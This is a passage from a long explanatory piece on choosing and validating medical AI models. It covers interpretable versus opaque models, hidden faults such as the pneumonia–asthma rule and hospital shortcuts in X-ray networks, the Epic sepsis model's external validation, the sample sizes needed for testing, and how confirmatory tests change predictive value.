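The first bracket cannot be negative, by Blackman and Veerapen's argument about subsets. The second can be, because an algorithm choosing from a large, flexible group of models is more likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the data. This risk shrinks as the data grow, with the standard upper limit on *E* falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases.

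Some invented numbers show how the two brackets interact. Suppose the best possible model has an error rate of 5% and the best interpretable one 6%. With 500 training cases, the algorithm's error might be 3 percentage points above the best possible when it can choose any model, and 1 point above the best interpretable model's when it must choose an interpretable one. The interpretable model is then more accurate, with 7% error against 8%. With 50,000 cases, those gaps might shrink to a tenth of their size, and the interpretable model is less accurate, with 6.1% error against 5.3%. A small hospital and a national programme could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same two methods.

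A good interpretable model may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three parts joined by "or", each a list of conditions joined by "and". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, although an efficient algorithm can find a longer, less readable formula that does the same job. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but she thinks avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work when the stakes are high.

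### Data in tables

Most of the evidence concerns tables of named measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Rudin says that for most noisy problems of this kind, very small models do about as well as complicated ones. Her examples include credit scoring, where Bruce Hoadley of the company Fair Isaac found that a scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. In a 2018 competition, the organisers asked entrants to predict loan defaults with an opaque model and then explain it, but an interpretable model did just as well.

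Rudin also describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence about opaque models, because COMPAS is secret rather than too complicated to follow. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. But she reports that standard machine-learning methods do about as well as interpretable ones at predicting re-arrest.

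Rudin develops interpretable methods and chose these examples, so broader comparisons are better evidence. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, researchers describe testing interpretable and opaque models on nearly 100 benchmark datasets. An interpretable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy on almost 70% of them, but presumably not on the other 30% or so. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which combinations of many models only slightly outperformed single decision trees and rule lists.

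Some recent papers compare interpretable models with neural networks, which are not always the most accurate alternative. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each measurement, remain competitive with neural networks on data in tables, particularly small ones, but that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on such data. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, usually far too many for a person to follow. An additive model could therefore match a neural network and still be less accurate than the best opaque model.

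The network in *XNNTab* matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and was slightly worse on another. It beat the other interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so those models must have been less accurate than an interpretable model can be. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It found that the characteristics of a dataset indicated which methods would do best when the task was to predict a quantity. It found no such clear ranking when the task was to sort cases into classes, as in diagnosis. A hospital should therefore try several interpretable methods before it reports an accuracy gap.

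Some simple models do well in medicine. Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults from questionnaires and interviews. In preliminary research, a decision tree did best of the algorithms the developers tried, at about 85%. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) cites a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already used.

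An interpretable model may be as accurate as an opaque one and still not help the people who use it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied models for public policy and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also found that interpretable models were no more explainable than opaque ones. One possible reason is that more information about a model can confuse its users. With tabular data, a hospital can expect little or no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model, but it should also check whether its staff understand the interpretable one.

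### Images and text

Rudin does not extend her claim about small models to images and text, where she says neural networks dominate. She attributes the difference to noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains one, so the right answer is not random. Medical images don't fit this description well, because two people's X-rays can look alike when only one has tuberculosis. The bigger obstacle for small models is probably her other condition, that a simple function must be able to approximate the complicated one. A short list of rules about individual pixels is very unlikely to do what an image network does.

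Researchers have built partly readable networks. Rudin describes one that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. To identify a bird, it might measure how closely the head and throat resemble those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities. So far, she says, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. Grote describes BagNets, which score small patches of an image and combine the scores in a simple final step. Their accuracy came close to that of the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A person can follow the final step in both designs, but many layers of arithmetic still produce the score for each part. Grote calls this moderate interpretability. He doubts that a regression equation or decision tree could replace a deep network that performs extremely well on a clinical task.

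Barnett and colleagues built a comparison-based network to assess breast lesions on mammograms. They measured the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. The network scored about 0.84, and radiologists scored 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how an ordinary deep network would have scored, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by using the interpretable design.

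Published scores may exaggerate the advantage of opaque models. Grote cites a review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, who found that the top models on one medical-imaging benchmark had very noisy results on another. He thinks a more constrained model could perform more consistently across hospitals. Testing the opaque model and the constrained one at a second hospital would show whether he is right.

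### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The asthma case is the best-known argument for giving up some accuracy, and it began with a comparison of this kind. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several machine-learning methods on a database of pneumonia patients to help decide which patients to admit. According to Caruana's (2017) talk slides, about 10% of pneumonia patients die, so hospitals want to admit those at high risk. Those at low risk can go home with antibiotics and call if they don't improve.

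Neural networks were best at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. But another method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma in the records had died less often only because they had received intensive care, so the rule didn't show who could safely go home.

The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody knew about. The researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method.

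In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model. Its score has the form

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + f_3(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

Each *f* is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data and a doctor can view on a graph. In a plain linear model, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score, but here the curve can rise, fall or level off. A talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The researchers could easily see that it had learned the asthma pattern, and they found another pattern among patients with a history of chest pain. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, explains that because the model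 is modular, people can remove such a pattern, for instance by setting the asthma term to zero, without changing the other curves.

Removing the asthma term would probably make the model less accurate on more records from the same hospitals, so an accuracy comparison would have counted the opaque model's most dangerous feature in its favor. Setting the term to zero stops the model from treating asthma itself as protective, but it doesn't show how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care. Other measurements that tend to go with asthma may also still lower the predicted risk.

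Caruana concludes in his slides that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients, even if its test results look excellent. The case shows that good test results are not enough, but it doesn't prove that this requirement is necessary, because there are ways to look for hidden faults without reading the model. A single case also can't show how common such faults are.

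### Comparing the gap with the risk of a hidden fault

A designer needs to measure a known loss of accuracy and a possible fault in the same unit to weigh one against the other. In the invented programme of 10,000 people, suppose missing one sick person does as much harm as 50 false alarms. Suppose also that the opaque model may have a hidden fault that would cut its sensitivity from 92% to 70%, and that inspection would have caught such a fault in the interpretable model. The last row of the table adds a better interpretable model, which misses only one more sick person than the opaque model and raises the same number of false alarms.

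| | People missed | False alarms | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, no fault | 8 | 495 | 400 + 495 = 895 |
| Opaque model, hidden fault | 30 | 495 | 1,500 + 495 = 1,995 |
| Interpretable model | 16 | 693 | 800 + 693 = 1,493 |
| Better interpretable model | 9 | 495 | 450 + 495 = 945 |

Let *p* be the probability that the opaque model has the fault. Its expected harm is 895 + 1,100*p*, because the fault adds 22 missed people at 50 points each. The original interpretable model does less harm on average if

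$$895 + 1{,}100\,p > 1{,}493, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{598}{1{,}100} \approx 54\%$$

A designer who thought a serious fault was that likely should not use the opaque model. For the better interpretable model, the sum is 50 / 1,100, or about 4.5%, and many people would believe that an opaque model has that chance of a serious hidden fault. The case for the interpretable model therefore depends heavily on how good an interpretable model someone has built.

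The same calculation works for other numbers. If one miss counts as *w* false alarms, the interpretable model misses *m* more people and raises *a* more false alarms, and the fault would add *d* misses, then the break-even probability is

$$p = \frac{w\,m + a}{w\,d}$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Break-even for the interpretable model | Break-even for the better one |
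|---|---|---|
| As above | 54% | 4.5% |
| One miss counts as 100 false alarms | 45% | 4.5% |
| One miss counts as 20 false alarms | 81% | 4.5% |
| One miss counts as 10 false alarms | Never better | 4.5% |
| The fault cuts sensitivity only to 85% | Never better | 14% |
| Inspection would catch only half of such faults | Never better | 9% |

The weight of 50 is a value judgement that depends on what happens to people after a false alarm. A sputum test is a small burden and a biopsy is a larger one. When the team in Tondo last raised its threshold, by its own estimate it missed one more case for about every 57 tests it avoided. A weight of 50 is therefore close to the trade-off a real programme made, although that programme also had limited laboratory capacity.

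The assumption about inspection is more doubtful. The last row of the table assumes both models are equally likely to have the fault and would miss the same number of extra people because of it. Even a 50% chance of catching the fault may be optimistic. Grote cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to spot mistakes even in quite simple models, because they had too much information to take in. The asthma rule was easy to notice because it contradicted something every doctor knew.

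Nobody can look up *p*. The pneumonia model and the Covid-19 models that relied on text markers show that serious faults occur, but known failures don't give the failure rate among all models. It is easier to calculate the break-even probability first, then ask whether the tests on the opaque model have been good enough to bring *p* below it.

The score also counts all misses equally. In the pneumonia case, the harm would have fallen on patients with asthma. A designer may reasonably want more protection against a fault that harms one group than against the same number of misses spread across everyone.

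### When to accept the less accurate model

Cinà and colleagues think that people should decide case by case whether to accept a loss of accuracy. The calculation suggests what to look for. The less accurate model becomes a better choice as more of these conditions hold:

- The measured gap is small, and its margin of error rules out a large one. This is more likely with noisy data in tables than with images.
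- The records could mislead both models in a way that further testing on similar records would not reveal, for example because past treatment changed the outcomes.
- A hidden fault would cause many misses, or would concentrate them in one group.
- Someone who knows the disease and how local hospitals treat it will inspect the interpretable model, and has the authority to change it or stop its use.
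- The people affected have a claim to see the calculation itself, as patients who lose out on a donated liver do. The harm score leaves this out, so a designer has to consider it separately.

If only the last condition holds, the designer is asking some patients to bear extra harm so that others can be given reasons for decisions, and should say so openly.

A hospital often cannot check even the first condition, because the seller has built only an opaque model. Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make companies that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would give hospitals the figure they need, but a company has little reason to build a strong rival to its own product, so a hospital that can afford it should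 ask someone else to build the interpretable model.

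## Testing an opaque model well enough to use it unexplained

If all the scan-reading software on sale is opaque, a hospital that wants to use it has to test it for hidden faults. In the invented programme of 10,000 people, the opaque model did less harm than the better interpretable one only if the chance of a serious hidden fault was below about 4.5%. A fairly small test can bring the chance below that level.

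Suppose the designer initially estimates a 20% chance that the model has the fault. The hospital runs the model on 60 local people whose disease a biopsy has confirmed, and rejects it if it misses more than 10 of them. A sound model misses 8% of sick people and would pass this test 99% of the time, while a model with the fault misses 30% and would pass 1.4% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the fault drops from 20% to about 0.35%.

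This works only for faults that show up among those 60 people. A model that missed every patient in a group making up a tenth of the sick, but was otherwise sound, would still pass about half the time. The hospital therefore needs several tests for different faults.

### Five tests in order

Developers usually hold back some of their own cases and test the model on those. The result applies to future cases only if they come from the same source. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* quotes Breiman, who called this the one assumption behind this kind of modelling. The hospital should therefore begin by testing the model on cases from places that supplied no training data. Such a test can still miss a fault that is present in every hospital's data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a collapsed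 lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many X-rays that show the condition also show the tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could score well at every hospital and still miss emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

Next, the hospital splits the results by age, sex, ward, scanner and anything else that might matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* for a model that scores patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 hospital visits, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going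 home from the emergency department. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from the very sick, which raised the overall figure. Splitting the results will not reveal a weakness in a group that nobody recorded, and the figures for small groups are unreliable.

The third test is calibration. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. This matters whenever someone acts on the percentage itself, and it depends on how common the disease is. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of one hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at another. If nothing else differed, a stated risk of 50% that was correct at the first hospital would have these odds at the second:

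$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.012/0.988}{0.342/0.658} \approx 0.023$$

That is a risk of about 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had a smaller error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. Good calibration is also not enough on its own, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

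In a silent run, the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live cases, no better than guessing. The team found changes in the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images. After the team corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent cases. Practice varies a lot. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent runs, and *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent runs of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months.

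A silent run cannot show how doctors will respond to the output or whether patients will benefit. That takes a trial, preferably a randomised one, and *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that such trials are expensive. If 10% of patients with a disease die and a model would reduce this to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could still miss rare harms, and it would test only one version of the model in the hospitals that took part.

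### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model gets its answers from something that merely accompanies the disease in its training data. Zech and colleagues' study of 158,323 chest X-rays is a clear example. The X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers used X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai to train a network to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

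The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. Mount Sinai contributed 14,515 of the two hospitals' 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, so a model could do well on the combined data by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

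A second network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 squares, on average about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

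To check that the shortcut was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of them had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
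| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from the original hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana, though 39 cases may have been too few to detect a difference. The hospitals also labelled their X-rays differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted cases as pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

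Some hospitals now test opaque software on their own patients before using it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists could not see the software's output.

### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that most American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

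Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients. They had 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports the results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). So in every 1,000 stays, about 180 led to an alert and about 70 involved sepsis, but the alerts caught only about 23 of those 70.

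Epic had reported much better results, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's definition of sepsis was too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals, though its analysis wasn't wrong. When Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of Epic's model, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 on the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

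The original model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The model could therefore look accurate by following the doctor's suspicions, and its alert would come too late to be much help. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, think that the antibiotics and the definition of sepsis may both have contributed to the original model's poor performance.

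Like COMPAS, the original model was proprietary but probably simple enough to follow, since it was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Its replacement, which Epic released in 2022, is a boosted-tree model and really is opaque. Hospitals train it on their own records before using it. Across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. The opaque model was better at every site, but it was also trained locally, so we can't conclude much about opacity itself from the comparison.

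The new version still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Staff could see the new version's alerts during the study, and an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, so that staff did not see its alerts. Counting only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC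 from 0.89 to 0.75. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Whether explanations would have found the faults

| Fault | Test that would expose it | Would an explanation have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray network used the hospital as a clue | Separate results for each hospital, or X-rays from a third hospital | Perhaps partly. A heatmap might highlight the metal marker, but most of the image carried the clue |
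| A network looks for chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs | Separate results for patients without a tube | Quite possibly, if the heatmap highlights the tube |
| The sepsis model followed doctors' suspicions | Counting only scores from before doctors acted | Yes. A list of inputs would show the antibiotics |
| Billing codes made the sepsis model look accurate | Comparison with a clinical definition of sepsis | No. The fault was in the reference standard |

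The easiest way to check the X-ray network would have been to calculate its results separately for each hospital, because the researchers already had the data. Explanations can help locate a fault, but they don't show how much harm it does. A doctor who saw antibiotics in the sepsis formula would have good reason to worry, but would still need a test to learn that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

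Looking at the data can be as useful as looking inside the model. Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two sources apart perfectly, and because pneumonia was more common on the wards, it could use the source to help predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images.

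### How many sick people a test needs

A test that finds no missed cases does not prove that the model never misses any. If the model misses a share *m* of people with the disease, the chance that it misses none of *n* such people is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

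With 60 sick people and no misses, the hospital can rule out a miss rate above 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300. If 1% of the population has the disease, finding 300 sick people means screening about 30,000. Each missed case raises the requirement:

| Cases missed | Sick people needed to rule out 5% | Sick people needed to rule out 1% | People to screen for the 1% bound, at 1% prevalence |
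|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 126 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 155 | 775 | 77,500 |

The truck in Tondo screened almost 15,000 people in a year, so screening 30,000 at that rate would take about two years. Everyone screened would also need the reference standard. Developers can save time by recruiting people who already have a diagnosis, but these people often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

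The hospital also has to fix the threshold before the test, since any model can avoid misses by flagging everyone. Each group needs its own sick patients, so ruling out a 5% miss rate separately in four age groups takes at least 240 of them. With only 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana data could not have ruled out a miss rate of 7% even if the network had found them all.

The opaque model in the invented example missed 8 of 100 sick people. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, so a hospital that could accept no more than 10% would need a larger test. This bound accounts only for chance, not for a change of hospital or scanner.

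### The evidence behind authorised products

Few authorised products have published evidence of this quality. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and they classed four of those trials as retrospective, meaning they used existing records. Three trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

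These figures may be too low, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 devices and found 41 with a prospective study, one that follows new patients, and another 12 with a randomised one, together about 6%. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found prospective testing for 5% of 717 radiology devices, and testing with a human operator for 8%. So the share with visible prospective evidence is roughly 2% to 6%.

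Results by group were also scarce. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study of some kind for 505 devices, of which 29% had results by sex and 23% by age. Companies later recalled 13 of these 505 devices (2.6%), compared with 17 of the 218 (7.8%) whose summaries said there had been no clinical study. This does not show that the studies prevented recalls, because the devices with and without studies may have been different kinds of product. Companies recalled 12% of devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software.

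*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe in March 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% of the 173 had evidence on anything beyond accuracy, such as doctors' decisions or patients' health. Of the 421 papers added since the earlier review, 41% used data from more than one centre and 16% were prospective. A study can use data from several centres without testing the model at a new one. Zech and colleagues' misleading figure of 0.931, for example, came from two hospitals that had both supplied training data.

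Evidence also varies among products that do similar work. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial and validation in several countries for LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease. For OphtAI, another eye-image product, it lists only retrospective evidence and no external validation. Breast screening is unusual in having large trials.

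A company may have evidence that it hasn't published, because European law requires clinical evidence for certification but does not make it public. Some products, such as software that measures the volume of part of the brain, can also reasonably rely on accuracy studies instead of a trial. But authorisation alone doesn't show that an opaque model is safe to use unexplained, so a hospital should ask the company for its evidence and then run its own tests.

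### Evidence to ask for, and when to ask again

Unexplained use is reasonable if the hospital has evidence of the following:

- The model was accurate at hospitals that supplied no training data, at a threshold fixed beforehand and against a reference standard that doctors accept.
- The tests included enough sick people to rule out an unacceptable miss rate, and applied the reference standard to at least a random sample of the people the model cleared.
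- The results hold for each important patient group, ward and scanner.
- The scores were accurate before doctors had acted on their own suspicions.
- The percentages are calibrated to local patients, if anyone will act on them.
- A silent run on local patients gave similar results.
- A trial has shown that patients benefit, if the output will determine treatment directly.

A trial is less necessary when everyone the model flags gets a good confirmatory test, as in Tondo, because a false alarm then does less harm. The evidence on missed cases still has to be just as strong, because people the model misses never get the test.

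Some changes make the old evidence unreliable:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner or image format | The model may fail completely, as the infant kidney model did | The silent run, with results by scanner |
| Different patients, or a change in how common the disease is | The percentages and the share of false alarms change | Calibration, the choice of threshold and results by group |
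| A new model version, or retraining | The old results describe a different model | All the accuracy tests and the silent run, and possibly the trial |
| New habits of testing or treatment | An input such as an antibiotic order no longer means what it did | The silent run, counting only scores from before doctors act |

The hospital's monitoring may detect the effects of a change to the model or the scanners, but only after the model has made mistakes on real patients. The hospital's contract should therefore require the company to announce each new version in advance, and the radiology department should tell whoever runs the model before replacing a scanner.

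## Following a positive result with a confirmatory test

If a model's errors are independent of a confirmatory test's errors, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how many of the model's false alarms the test removes.

### Two positive results in a row

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. In the invented programme, 100 of the 10,000 people have the disease, so the odds that any one of them has it are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of positive results among sick people divided by the rate among healthy people:

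$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

For the opaque model the ratio is 0.92 / 0.05 = 18.4. The odds rise to 18.4 to 99, which is the same thing as the predictive value of 15.7%. Suppose the programme then gives every flagged person a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Its ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, so after two positive results the odds are

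$$\frac{1}{99}\times 18.4\times 47.5\approx 8.8$$

Odds of 8.8 to 1 are a probability of 89.8%. Counting people gives the same answer. The test confirms 95% of the 92 sick people whom the model flagged, and wrongly confirms 2% of the 495 healthy ones. (The fractions of a person below are averages over many such programmes.)

| After the model and the test | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
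| Tests the programme has to run | 587 | 777 |
| Sick people confirmed | 87.4 | 79.8 |
| Healthy people wrongly confirmed | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Sick people missed | 12.6 | 20.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 89.8% | 85.2% |

The confirmatory test removes almost all the false alarms but increases the number of misses. However accurate it is, it can't find the 8 sick people whom the opaque model cleared, because they never take it. It also wrongly clears another 4.6 sick people whom the model flagged.

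With the confirmatory test, the interpretable model raises only 4 more false alarms than the opaque one, down from 198 without it. The gap in missed people hardly changes, falling from 8 to 7.6. A designer who prefers the interpretable model should therefore consider lowering its threshold. If that raised its sensitivity to 92% and cut its specificity to 87%, the programme would confirm the same 87.4 sick people as with the opaque model and wrongly confirm about 26 healthy ones. It would also have to run 1,379 tests instead of 587. Where tests are cheap and harmless, the extra ones may be worth running to have a model that people can follow.

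The programme could also skip the model and test all 10,000 people. It would find 95 of the 100 sick people, but it would also wrongly identify 198 healthy people as sick, so only 32% of its positive results would be right. Using the model first saves tests and makes a positive test result more likely to be right.

### When the model and the test make the same mistake

All these figures assume that healthy people flagged by the model are no more likely than other healthy people to test positive on the confirmatory test. Suppose instead that 20% of the healthy people the model flags also test positive. Then 99 healthy people get a second positive result alongside the 87.4 sick ones. The predictive value falls from 89.8% to 46.9%, so more than half of the people starting treatment would not have the disease.

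| Share of the model's false alarms that also fool the test | Healthy people wrongly confirmed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 9.9 | 89.8% |
| 5% | 24.8 | 77.9% |
| 10% | 49.5 | 63.8% |
| 20% | 99 | 46.9% |
| 40% | 198 | 30.6% |

This would not show up in the test's published specificity. A specificity of 98% means the test is wrong about 198 of the 9,900 healthy people. If half of those 198 are among the 495 whom the model flagged, the specificity is still 98% overall, but only 80% in the group that takes the test. The last row of the table is the worst case, where all 198 are in that group.

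*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* calls this conditional dependence: the second test's sensitivity and specificity differ according to the first test's result. A veterinary paper on a gut infection in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the usual formula. If the programme counts someone as positive only after two positive results, then

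$$\text{combined specificity} = 1-\left[(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)+c\right]$$

where *Sp*₁ and *Sp*₂ are the two specificities and *c* is the covariance, the extra share of healthy people who fool both tests beyond what chance would produce. In the example, chance alone would produce 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. With 99 of 9,900 people fooling both, the actual share is 0.01, so *c* is 0.009.

A confirmatory test can repeat the first test's error if it uses the same evidence, as when a second person reads the same image. It can also repeat the error when it uses different evidence, if one condition in the patient affects both tests. For example, someone who had tuberculosis a few years ago may have scars that show on an X-ray and remnants of dead bacteria in their sputum. Xpert can't tell whether the bacteria it detects are alive, so both tests can be positive even though the person no longer has the disease.

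Repeating a test has a similar weakness. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* points out that a second run of the same test under the same conditions, perhaps interpreted by the same person, may not be an independent observation. It recommends following a first positive result with a different kind of test.

A model can also learn the confirmatory test's mistakes during training. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used a model trained on ultrasound measurements of the heart, and ultrasound was then used to confirm its flags. If the scans tended to understate how well a certain type of heart pumps, the model could learn to flag those hearts, and the scans would wrongly confirm the flags. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an ordinary accuracy study would not reveal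 it, because it would also use ultrasound as the reference standard.

Among sick people, shared errors do less harm in a programme that tests only those the model flags. Suppose the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the test, so that the test finds 90 of the 92 sick people the model flags but would have found only 5 of the 8 it cleared. The test's overall sensitivity is still 95%, but the programme misses 10 people instead of the 12.6 expected if the errors were independent. However, if staff later give the same test to people with low scores to look for missed cases, it will overlook more of them than its published sensitivity suggests.

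A hospital should ask how accurate the confirmatory test is among people flagged by the kind of AI model it uses. Figures from another programme may not transfer. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, accuracy estimates are generally biased if the analysis ignores that the first result decided who got the second test. The size of the bias depends partly on how common the disease is and how far the tests' errors overlap.

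### Choosing the model's threshold

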